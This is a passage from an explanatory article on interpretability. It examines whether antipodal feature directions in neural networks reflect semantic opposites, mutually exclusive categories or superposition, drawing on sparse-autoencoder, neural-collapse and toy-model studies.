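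The most relevant of these tasks is spurious correlation removal. A classifier learns to tell professors from nurses on biased data where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, and the experimenter then tries to remove its reliance on gender by switching off a few latents. AbsTopK does best in all eight settings, with an average score of 0.25 against 0.21 for JumpReLU. We would expect this advantage if opposite directions encode opposite meanings, because switching off one signed latent would then remove both ends of the gender axis, while with a non-negative dictionary the experimenter has to find the latents for both ends.

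Zhu and colleagues also steered models to behave more safely. In the table below, each cell gives the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The last column is for difference in means, which steers with the average activation on one labelled class of examples minus the average on another.

| Model, layer | No steering | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
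|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 79.1 / 75.0 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 78.5 / 75.7 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma2-2B, 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma2-2B, 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 69.8 / 48.2 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

AbsTopK beats the other two SAEs on both measures every time, though sometimes by less than a point. It performs about as well as difference in means, which needs labelled examples.

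Two other papers give further reasons to allow negative values. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that pairs of opposite directions halve what a dictionary of a given size can represent, and break the conditions under which theory guarantees that two training runs will find the same dictionary. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Component Analysis* that the non-linear step in SAE encoders may be unnecessary. On 27 sets of counterfactual pairs from Park and colleagues, the best version of their method, which allows negative entries, matched the concepts with correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for ordinary SAEs. However, their method differs from an SAE in several other ways. Their theory also gives each value of a concept its own component, so male and female would not share one.

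How much a signed dictionary saves depends on how common the pairs are. Wieciech and colleagues, whose example of an axis is "pressure too high" against "pressure too low", calculate that if a share p of all features come in exactly opposed pairs, a dictionary of H latents can shrink to

H(1 − p/2)

If p is 10 percent, using signed latents reduces the number of latents by only 5 percent. Each signed latent needs a few extra parameters, but for activations with 2,048 entries, the total parameter count still falls once p exceeds about 0.3 percent. Wieciech and colleagues cannot observe p directly, so they measured the share of their trained signed latents that were active often enough on both sides to calibrate each side. This share ranged from 4 to 77 percent, depending on the model, the site within it and the size of the dictionary.

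This range shows that SAEs use the second sign, but a latent can be useful on both sides without having opposite meanings there. An SAE could save just as much space by putting unrelated concepts, such as "recipe" and "baseball", on the positive and negative sides of a latent. Wieciech and colleagues warn of this, and when they had the two sides judged blind, they rarely found an opposition that anyone could name. Zhu and colleagues show that a two-sided axis produces an antipodal pair in an ordinary SAE, but they do not show the converse, that an antipodal pair comes from a two-sided axis of meaning.

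### Antipodal pairs in an image model

The pairs in DINOv2 are more direct evidence, because nobody chose the concepts in advance. The SAE in *Into the Rabbit Hull* learned 32,000 directions in a 768-dimensional space, and only eight could be active on any one patch of an image. The learned directions included a small number of nearly antipodal pairs, such as left and right, and the pairs mentioned earlier for vertical and horizontal lines and for white and black shirts.

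Chance cannot explain such pairs. Cosines between random directions in 768 dimensions are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.036. Even among the roughly 500 million pairs of 32,000 random directions, the lowest cosine would be around −0.2. This SAE also required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations (approximated by 128,000 cluster centres), so both members of an antipodal pair are blends of activations that actual images produced.

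The study describes many of the antipodal pairs as semantically opposed, but it supports this with selected examples and does not report what share of all antipodal pairs are opposites. That share matters because ten striking pairs would be strong evidence for the antonymy account if there were twelve pairs in total, but weak evidence if there were a thousand.

Two vectors with a cosine near −1 have almost nothing in common, by the formula given earlier for shared and differing parts, so the directions for white and black shirts cannot both contain much of "shirt". Other latents active on the same patches presumably represent the shirt. If so, the two directions may represent only light and dark, and the labels describe the images that activate the latents more fully than they describe the directions.

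The study also tested a rival explanation for the geometry, that concepts have similar directions because they fire together. Co-activation and similarity of direction had the weak correlation of 0.28 reported earlier, and the method itself may have produced part of it. Multiplying each pair's co-activation by the similarity of its directions and adding up the results gives the total squared length of the reconstructed activations, which cannot be negative. According to a footnote in the study, a positive relation may therefore be built into any method that rebuilds activations as weighted sums.

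A weak correlation between firing patterns and geometry slightly helps the antonymy account, because it leaves most of the geometry unexplained. If firing patterns fixed the geometry, meaning would have little left to explain. But a weak correlation doesn't show that meaning explains the rest.

### Any two points are opposite about their midpoint

The main objection to much of this evidence is geometrical. Take any two different points a and b, with midpoint m = (a + b)/2. Then

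a − m = (a − b)/2

b − m = −(a − b)/2

Any two distinct points have a cosine of exactly −1 when measured from their midpoint, whatever they represent. A researcher could subtract a model's average activation on baseball reports from its average activation on recipes and get a recipe–baseball axis with perfectly opposed ends. Any direction computed as the difference between two class means, or from word pairs, has an opposite by construction.

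Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, show how convincing such a direction can look. They had Qwen and Gemma models classify short logical arguments as valid or invalid. For each layer, they subtracted the mean activation before an "invalid" answer from the mean before a "valid" answer. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, adding or subtracting this vector reversed nearly all of the model's answers. The vector was fairly similar to one for true and false statements (average cosines of 0.53 to 0.64) but much less similar to those for two control concepts, so it was not just a general direction for choosing between two labels.

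Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model uses a direction, and their experiments are good evidence that it does. But the reversals are poor evidence that the ends of the direction are opposites, even though valid and invalid are. With only two answers available, moving the activations from one cluster to the other should change the answer for any two classes that the model separates, including recipes and baseball.

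Averaging over several pairs helps only if the test uses pairs left out of the average. Even if ten difference vectors are random, each has a cosine of about 1/√10, or 0.32, with their average, because it is part of that average. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a new random vector would have a cosine with the average within a few hundredths of zero. Marinov and colleagues therefore left out each pair in turn.

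Evidence for an axis of meaning has to come from cases that played no part in finding it. New pairs of opposites should line up with the axis, each the right way round. Differences between languages also pass this test, even though languages are not opposites, so intermediate cases matter more. An axis estimated from "hot" and "cold" and their synonyms should place "cool" and "lukewarm" between them, in the right order. The intermediate cases must differ in degree, as these do, because a mixture, such as a text that is half English and half French, would probably also fall between the two ends.

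Of the studies described here, Kozlowski and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard. Their human ratings are graded, so a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 means that the axes put many words in roughly the right order, and most of the words, such as "thief", "tornado" and "box", have no obvious antonym. Some words may have been used both to define the axes and to test them, since "calm" and "slow" are among the rated words and also name ends of two of the scales. A handful of such words could raise the correlations a little but could hardly account for them.

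More seriously, the axes may not be specific. Because so many scales partly reflect how good or bad something is, an axis for kind and cruel could order words fairly well just by separating good things from bad ones. The rescaling result is evidence against this being the whole explanation, since about four-fifths of the match remained after correlations between directions were removed. A stricter test would check whether the kind–cruel axis still orders words by kindness when people rate those words as equally good.

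The objection applies less to the antipodal pairs in DINOv2, because the SAE had no labelled classes to subtract and the cosines are measured from the origin, not from the midpoint of each pair. But these pairs also need to be tested on intermediate cases. If white and black shirts are the ends of one axis, grey shirts should activate both latents weakly or not at all, and should fall between white and black shirts when projected onto that axis.

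Even if vertical and horizontal lines passed the test, the result would be ambiguous. A line turned by 180 degrees looks the same, so a natural way to represent a line at angle θ is by the point (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) on a circle. Horizontal and vertical are then opposite points, and the diagonals fall midway between them, as the test requires. But every orientation has an opposite on this circle, so a line at 10 degrees is as opposed to one at 100 degrees as horizontal is to vertical, although no one seems to need antonyms for those two angles.

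## The case that they encode mutually exclusive categories

On the category account, mutual exclusion is enough to explain why two features are negatively related. Unlike the antonymy account, it therefore covers sets of any size, such as red, green and blue. Negative relations between these colour features would help a network choose among the colours, because evidence for red is evidence against green and blue.

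### The geometry of K classes

Suppose a network represents K classes by vectors u₁, …, u_K, each of length 1, and that these vectors sum to zero. The squared length of the sum is then also zero. Expanding it gives K terms of the form uᵢ · uᵢ, each equal to 1, and K(K − 1) terms of the form uᵢ · uⱼ, each equal to the cosine between two different vectors. If c is the average of those cosines,

0 = ‖u₁ + … + u_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c

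c = −1/(K − 1)

The average cosine is therefore −1 for two classes, −0.5 for three, about −0.11 for ten and about −0.01 for a hundred. No set of K vectors can have a lower average, because the squared length of the sum of their unit vectors cannot be negative. If all the cosines are equal, the vectors point to the corners of a regular simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a regular tetrahedron for four.

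Any set of points sums to zero when measured from its own mean. Two points, for example, lie in opposite directions from their midpoint. Subtracting the mean therefore produces part of this result automatically. The category account is more informative if training itself produces the arrangement.

### Neural collapse

In classifiers, training does tend to produce it. A classifier has a weight vector w_k for each class and gives that class the score w_k · h, where h is the activation vector at the last layer. It then converts the scores into probabilities. For one training example, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to w_k is

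(p_k − y_k) h

where p_k is the probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The p's sum to 1 and so do the y's, so the gradients for all the classes sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the weight vectors unchanged, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero.

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported a stronger pattern called neural collapse. It appears when training continues after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* lists its four parts. The activations for each class converge on their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, converge on the corners of a regular simplex. The weight vectors converge on the same directions as these class means, and the network comes to choose whichever class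 has the nearest mean.

The simplex is regular because the loss treats equally common classes alike. The usual theory also lets the activations take any values, so similarities between the inputs cannot influence the arrangement. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) gives the example of pictures of cars, which end up as far from pictures of trucks as from pictures of dogs. If some classes are more common than others, the arrangement depends on how common they are, but still not on what they mean.

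With only two classes, the cosine between their weight vectors is −1 whatever the classes are. A classifier trained to separate recipes from baseball reports would end up with exactly opposite weight vectors, as would one trained to separate hot days from cold days. This strengthens the earlier objection about midpoints, because training puts the two vectors on opposite sides of the origin without a researcher subtracting the midpoint.

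Researchers disagree about how far real networks collapse. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that inspecting the feature layers of deep networks does not support the collapse hypothesis.

### Partial collapse in language models

Predicting the next token is also a classification task, with one class per token. But a regular simplex with K corners needs K − 1 dimensions, so a simplex for the roughly 256,000 tokens of the language model Gemma-2B would not fit in its 2,048 dimensions. Even if it did, the cosine between any two corners would be about −0.000004. Many contexts also allow several next tokens, and *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) shows that full collapse of each class does not then minimise the loss. Still, *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) found that signs of collapse increased with size and training across hundreds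 of language models. These signs also correlated with better generalisation, even among models of the same size.

Zhao and colleagues studied how networks approach collapse. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with two colours and four shapes. Each input consisted of an arbitrary number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant of a shape such as "small circle", and the model had to output one of eight labels, in this case "red circle". The labels did not indicate that "red circle" and "red square" had anything in common. Early in training, however, the similarities between the model's activations closely followed the number of shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. By epoch 10,000 the activations had moved towards equal separation. Models trained on two more complex artificial languages went through a similar sequence but kept traces of the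 earlier structure.

The difference between the two stages affects how to interpret cosines. The table gives the values that each idealised pattern implies for "red circle" after subtracting the mean (they are calculated, not measured).

| Label compared with "red circle" | Number of such labels | Cosine if attributes set the geometry | Cosine after full collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, different shape | 3 | 0.2 | −0.14 |
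| Different colour, same shape | 1 | 0.2 | −0.14 |
| Different colour and shape | 3 | −0.6 | −0.14 |

The average cosine between pairs is −1/7 in both columns, as the derivation requires. But some pairs have positive cosines in the earlier stage, even though all eight labels exclude each other equally. So mutual exclusion sets only the average, and which pairs look opposed depends on the attributes they share.

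Large language models may never reach the later stage, because they are usually trained on each piece of text once, whereas the toy models were trained on the same data thousands of times. Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results apply to large language models. In the toy models, equal separation was also strongest near the output, while attribute-based structure could persist in earlier layers.

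### Red, green and blue

In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues found negative relations between categories in an image model. They generated a dataset of artificial pictures called Elements. In its simple version, each picture contains four objects, and each object is red, green or blue, has one of four shapes, and is spotted, striped or solid. They trained a six-layer network to recognise combinations such as "striped triangles", then estimated a direction for each colour, shape and texture.

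They represented each concept with a concept activation vector. For "red", they collected the network's activations on pictures in which all four objects were red, and on random pictures from the dataset. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the vector. They repeated this with different random pictures, normally 30 times per concept, and averaged the cosines between the vectors of different concepts.

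Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts, such as red, blue and green, often had negative cosines with each other. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the vector for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green", and that the network's directions therefore encode the fact that an object can have only one of these colours.

The choice of pictures offers a simpler explanation. Let r, g and b be what each colour contributes to the activations, and suppose everything else balances out. The all-red pictures contain r, and the random pictures contain (r + g + b)/3 on average. The difference is

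r − (r + g + b)/3 = (2r − g − b)/3

The matching differences for red, green and blue sum to zero. Even if r, g and b are perpendicular and equally long, the three concept vectors have cosines of −0.5 with each other. A linear classifier does not compute exactly this difference, but training favours a similar result, because green and blue objects are good evidence that a picture comes from the random group. The negative cosines therefore don't establish that the network represents the colours with opposed directions.

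They also don't show that red and green rarely appear together. Although each object has only one colour, about 62 percent of random pictures contain both red and green objects if the colours are equally common.

A second experiment shows that the vectors depend strongly on the training data. When Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which only triangles could be red, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became slightly similar. When every triangle was also red, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of a single concept's vector.

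In another case, changing the comparison pictures removed an expected opposition. In a network trained to detect melanoma, they estimated vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures (patterns of blood vessels), which they expected to be negatively related. With pictures labelled "absent" as the comparison group for both, the cosine was +0.11, and "regular" had a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. The pattern disappeared when they used random pictures instead. They suspect that the shared comparison group caused the pattern, which would make sense if both vectors partly represented the presence of visible vessels. The classifiers for the medical concepts were only 60 to 75 percent accurate, so this is weak evidence about the network itself, but it is a good reason to be careful with the method.

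### Categories as simplices

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the earlier work on binary concepts to sets such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile. Park, Choe and colleagues again used a model's output vectors, rescaled to remove correlations. In their theory, the vector for a category has the same positive dot product with every word in the category and zero with every other word, so the vector for "animal" has the same dot product with "dog" as with "cat".

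The vectors for K mutually exclusive categories provably form a simplex if the model can produce every possible distribution over those categories. If the vectors for three categories lay on one line, the model could not make "fish" more likely without also changing the odds of "bird" against "mammal", so the three vectors must form a triangle. The simplex need not be regular, and its corners need not sum to zero, so the proof does not imply negative cosines between the vectors.

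For categories with a common parent, the theory suggests positive cosines. A model should be able to make animals more likely without favouring birds over mammals. Park and colleagues show that this requires the vector for "bird" to be the vector for "animal" plus a part perpendicular to it, and likewise for "mammal". Suppose the perpendicular parts for six classes of animal are spread evenly, with cosines of −0.2, and are as long as the shared part. The full vectors for "bird" and "mammal" then have a cosine of (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. The cosine is negative only after subtracting the "animal" vector from both.

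They tested this in Gemma-2B on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words and projected the remaining words onto it, scaled so that members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Categories near each other in WordNet had similar vectors, as the theory predicts. Results were similar in LLaMA-3-8B.

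*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online post, made the main criticism. It ran the same code on categories filled with unrelated objects and on random, untrained output vectors, and found simplices in both. This is unsurprising, because a few random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex, and random vectors there are nearly perpendicular. The post also reports that joy and sadness looked perpendicular, though one would expect them to be opposed.

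Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. The perpendicular relation disappeared when a random category replaced a category's real parent. Shuffling the words also removed it, as long as the parent's and child's vectors came from separately chosen samples of words, while the real categories kept it. These controls are fairly good evidence for the hierarchy, but they don't show that the simplex is evidence of meaning. Park also pointed out that the critics' plot included no estimated vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between joy and sadness was +0.22, so these two opposites behaved like "bird" and "mammal", as members of a larger category.

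Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, replicated the hierarchical pattern in Gemma 2B and attributed it to the fact that words close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. For a tree that splits in two at every level, they proved that this makes the first principal component have the same sign for every word, while the second separates the two main branches and later ones separate smaller branches. In a small tree of organisms, plants and animals had opposite signs on the second component, and later components separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. The same pattern appeared in word2vec, an older method for deriving word vectors from co-occurrence.

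Of the evidence described here, this is the best for the category account in a language model. "Bird" and "fish" lie on opposite sides of an axis even though they are not opposites and their closeness in WordNet makes them more likely than most pairs to appear near each other. But Nava and Wyart selected trees with two branches at every split. Three evenly spaced branches would need two axes, and no two of them would be exactly opposite.

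### Telling a category from a scale

The category account explains sets of three or more well, but it explains few antipodal pairs, because evenly spread categories have cosines near −1 only when there are two of them. Recipes and baseball are two topics among many. If a network spread a hundred topics evenly, their cosines would be about −0.01, so if two arbitrary topics from such a large set are antipodal, something other than exclusion must have paired them. In DINOv2, even a set of 30 classes, with cosines of about −0.03, would be hard to distinguish from random directions.

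Semantic opposition and mutual exclusivity both predict a cosine of −1 for a set of two, so the geometry of the pair cannot be used to distinguish them. Checking whether the pair belongs to a larger set can help. If the directions for red and green have a cosine of about −0.5, there should be a third direction, for blue, at the same angle from both.

Another test is whether there is a neutral middle, but position along the axis is not enough to establish one. If red, green and blue form an equilateral triangle, green projects onto the midpoint of the line from red to blue, just as "lukewarm" should for "hot" and "cold". But green is far from that line. With vectors of length 1, it is 1.5 away from the midpoint, almost as far as red is from blue (1.73), whereas "lukewarm" should be close to the line if temperature is a single scale.

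Under full neural collapse, a classifier trained on "hot", "lukewarm" and "cold" as three separate, equally common classes would place them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, which would erase their order from cold to hot. Finding the three in order along a line therefore counts against a purely categorical representation.

Some pairs, such as odd and even, are opposites and also the only two classes in their set, so both accounts apply to them. A dataset can create a similar pair by leaving out other classes. The biased data on professors and nurses includes no other profession, so there is as much reason to expect a classifier trained on it to give those two opposite directions as there is with odd and even.

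## The case that they come from competition for limited dimensions

The competition account starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot make all their directions perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a reading along another feature's direction picks up part of it. Interference does the least harm when the two directions are opposite, provided that the two features are rarely active together.

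### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to work out by hand. Two features have strengths a and b, neither of which is ever negative, and the network has a single number h in which to store both. It gives them the weights +1 and −1 and reads each one back through a ReLU:

h = a − b

â = ReLU(h), b̂ = ReLU(−h)

If a is 0.8 and b is 0, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are correct. The first feature makes the second's reading negative, and the ReLU sets it to 0. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, then h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.3, so the total squared error is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. In general, the error is twice the square of the smaller value.

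Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, and its strength when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both are active with probability p², and the square of the smaller strength then averages 1/6, so the expected loss is p²/3. If the network instead stored only the first feature and always guessed the mean of the second, its expected loss would be p/3 − p²/4. It could also give both features the weight +1, but then each would appear at full strength in the reading of the other.

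| Arrangement | Expected loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions (+1, −1) | p²/3 | 0.0033 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| One stored, the other guessed | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.0308 | 0.104 | 0.098 |
| Same direction (+1, +1) | 2p/3 | 0.0667 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

Opposite directions give the lowest loss of the three whenever p is below 4/7. If the two features never occur together, opposite directions give zero loss at any p. The calculation uses only how often each feature is active and how often both are, not what the features mean.

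This arrangement depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that if two independent on/off features share a line in this way, a linear readout recovers only half of the variance of each, however rare they are. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a related result for features that a network reads linearly. If the vectors that write and read them all have lengths near 1, different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. An antipodal pair therefore stores two separate features efficiently only if a later non-linear step reads them.

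By the same arithmetic, and with the same strengths, a pair of features active together on a share q of inputs adds q/3 to the loss, so pairing topics that rarely appear together, such as recipes and baseball, adds less than pairing mentions of "slow" and "fast". But for rare features, the choice of partner hardly matters. If each is active on 0.4 percent of inputs, pairing two independent features adds about 0.000005, whereas leaving one out adds about 0.0013. Competition alone should therefore produce mostly arbitrary pairs.

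### What small trained networks do

A good arrangement on paper need not be one that training finds. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with small networks that compress n feature strengths into m numbers and then try to recover them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the network uses the same directions for reading and writing. In the synthetic data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's assigned importance.

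Without the ReLU, the networks stored only the m most important features, in perpendicular directions. With it, they stored more as the features became rarer. One network with five features and two dimensions stored two features when all five were always active. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two antipodal pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five, in a pentagon.

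In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity because the features formed antipodal pairs. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all interference if no two directions have a positive cosine. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet that condition, or two per dimension, and only m mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs reach that maximum. A network that stores more than two features per dimension will therefore have some positive interference. In a regular pentagon, for example, neighbouring directions have a cosine of +0.31. The trained networks used negative offsets to suppress the resulting false readings.

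Elhage and colleagues then correlated the features' activity. With two dimensions and two pairs of features that were never active together, the networks placed the members of each pair opposite one another. Four independent features can also form two antipodal pairs in a plane, so exclusion mainly determined which features were paired. Features that were always active together received perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there was not. When such features were active often enough, the two merged into one direction representing their sum.

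These results come from very simple networks. Elhage and colleagues described the geometry as in some ways "too elegant to be true" and thought some of it was likely peculiar to their model. Shi and colleagues cite a later toy model with a different loss, whose features tend to form one large overlapping group instead of the small polygons found in the ReLU networks. Antipodal pairs therefore depend on the training objective as well as on a shortage of dimensions.

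### Interference that helps

Real features have more complicated correlations than these synthetic ones. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trains the same kind of network on real text, while keeping the advantage that the true features are known. It takes the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing function words. Each sample combines 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which words occur there. The reconstruction of word i is

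f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is the interference.

Interference could only do harm in the two-feature calculation, but here it can help because the presence of one word is often evidence for another. "December" adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and a negative offset stops the network from reconstructing "Christmas" when only the words that usually appear with it are present. The network relies almost entirely on this effect to reconstruct the names associated with the Beatles. It barely reconstructs "Beatles" when that is the only word in the input. In real passages, it recovers more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81 percent of the held-out samples that contain the word.

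As a result, words that occur together have similar directions. In a network with 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as verbs, sports and proper names. The science cluster had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months appear in the same passages more often than distant ones. A two-layer transformer trained to track which words had appeared so far also developed clusters and a circle of months.

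These clusters count against a pure packing account, in which every overlap is harmful and features that often occur together most need to be kept apart. Elhage and colleagues found an early sign of the same effect in side-by-side directions, but only when their networks had no room for perpendicular ones.

### From circles to antipodal pairs

The most relevant experiment in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* uses 12 artificial features that stand for the months. Each sample starts from a point on the calendar circle, and the months near that point are likely to be active. The experiment trains networks with different numbers of dimensions on these samples.

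With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU networks arranged the 12 directions in a circle, as did networks without a ReLU. With six to ten dimensions, the ReLU networks arranged them in antipodal pairs instead. With 12, every feature had its own perpendicular direction. The change may have come at six because at most 2m directions can avoid positive cosines in m dimensions, so 12 directions need at least six. With fewer dimensions, some positive overlap is unavoidable, and the circle puts it between months that tend to occur together, where it helps.

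Antipodal pairs were therefore a sign of a moderate shortage of dimensions in these networks. This suggests testing any particular pair by changing the network's capacity and checking whether the pair remains.

But opposition also occurs outside the middle range. On a circle of 12 months, January lies opposite July, and a researcher who found that axis would reasonably label its ends "winter" and "summer". The network has learned only which months occur together, but in this case co-occurrence reflects the seasons. An arrangement that comes from compression can therefore still have a meaningful axis.

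Weight decay, which penalizes large squared weights, also affects which arrangement appears. Relying on the ReLU to remove interference requires a direction of length about 1 for each stored feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. Keeping only the main patterns of co-occurrence requires squared weights that add up to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the two totals are about 10,000 and 800. The semantic clusters weakened as the networks grew from 200 to 800 dimensions, and weight decay brought them back. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which is a reason to expect less antipodal packing in them than in the 2022 toy networks.

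Still, in one network with 800 dimensions, the older mechanism of filtering out interference applied to more words than helpful interference did. A linear readout could recover at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others reached that level only with a non-linear readout. Those 4,073 words cannot all have been in mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs, because 800 dimensions have room for only 800 such pairs, or 1,600 words. The published results on real text describe clusters and circles but include no count of antipodal pairs.

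### Detectors and quantities

Some geometry appears without any correlation in the data. To explain it, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something, such as the word "cat", is present. A value-coding feature represents a number that a linear readout can recover, such as an angle or a latitude.

The example is a small network trained to predict which of eight compass directions one American city lies in from another. The training pairs are drawn from the 1,000 largest cities, and no pair occurs more than once, so the data contain no pattern of cities that tend to appear together. The network nevertheless learned a map. Linear probes fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Keeping only the map coordinates in the embeddings lowered the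 network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing only those coordinates lowered it to 22 percent.

North and south are opposite in this network because it computes with latitude. The packing account is wrong for this axis, since explaining it requires neither a shortage of dimensions nor a pattern of co-occurrence. If a language model stores temperature in the same way, hot and cold are opposed as the antonymy account describes.

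*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* proposes checking whether a geometric structure matches the pattern of co-activation. A match suggests compression, and a mismatch suggests value-coding. For opposites, this check works best on features that are sometimes active together. Hot and cold are mutually exclusive descriptions of an object, so both explanations predict that their features will point in opposite directions.

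### From toy networks to large models

It is uncertain whether large language models have more features than dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions, but nobody has a comparable count of the features inside a model. The usual evidence for superposition is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that this does not establish superposition, which it still classes as a hypothesis for language models. Shi and colleagues describe an alternative explanation, in which the random starting weights can lead several features to the same neuron and training can leave them there, even if the model has room to separate them.

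Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how tokens share dimensions in the output matrices of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared cosine between token vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. This is close to the lowest value possible when there are many more vectors than dimensions. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, it corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. They also note that m dimensions can in principle hold about m²/2 vectors with overlaps this small. For 4,096 dimensions, that is more than eight million vectors, far more than the number of tokens in any of these models' vocabularies.

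Antipodal packing could still occur despite this result, because an average can hide a few extreme values. If each of 50,000 tokens had one exactly antipodal partner, those pairs would add only 0.00002 to the average squared cosine, which is about 0.00024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. They would barely change the value Liu and colleagues measured.

*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) plots the full distribution of cosines between input embeddings for various transformer models. In almost all of them, most cosines are positive, and a cosine near −1 "seems to be unheard of". This is good evidence that competition does not produce antipodal pairs of token vectors in large models. It is weaker evidence about features, because each token's vector combines many of them. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" can have a positive cosine because of the features they share, even if other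 features in them point in opposite directions.

For features, geometry gives a reason to doubt that the toy results carry over. Antipodal pairs are the unique best arrangement at two features per dimension. With 16,384 features in 2,048 dimensions, there are eight per dimension, and positive overlaps are unavoidable. A bound given by Shi and colleagues implies that a feature's squared cosines with all the others must add up to at least 7 on average. Small overlaps alone can reach that minimum, and so can an arrangement in which every feature has an exact opposite, which accounts for 1 of the 7. At this scale, a shortage of dimensions therefore allows antipodal pairs but gives much less reason to expect them.

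Stevinson and colleagues provide some evidence from trained image classifiers. They inserted a narrow layer before the output, varied its width, and measured the average size of the cosine between the vectors for different classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Narrowest layer | Average size of cosine | Widest layer | Average size of cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 dimensions | 0.61 | 10 dimensions | 0.12 |
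| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 dimensions | 0.16 | 100 dimensions | 0.06 |

Overlap grew as dimensions became scarce, as the competition account predicts. The amount was also close to what geometry requires. Ten evenly spaced directions in a plane have an average overlap of 0.61, and the ten corners of a regular simplex have an average of 0.11. But Stevinson and colleagues also compared networks trained from different random starting points and found that the same classes overlapped each time, with correlations of 0.80 or higher between the networks' sets of cosines. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, lay closer together. In their experiments with independent synthetic features, the angles instead differed arbitrarily from one run to the next. So it seems that scarcity determines how much the directions overlap and the data determine which ones do.

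The features of a large model may have fewer dimensions available than its width suggests. In a classifier with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, capturing 95 percent of the variance took 29 principal components with a weight decay of 0.1, but only 6 with a weight decay of 2.0.

The overlaps that researchers have measured between features in language models are systematic. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) found that the cosines between 32 semantic axes in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models closely followed the correlations between people's ratings on the same scales. An account of packing that considers only how rare features are does not predict this match.

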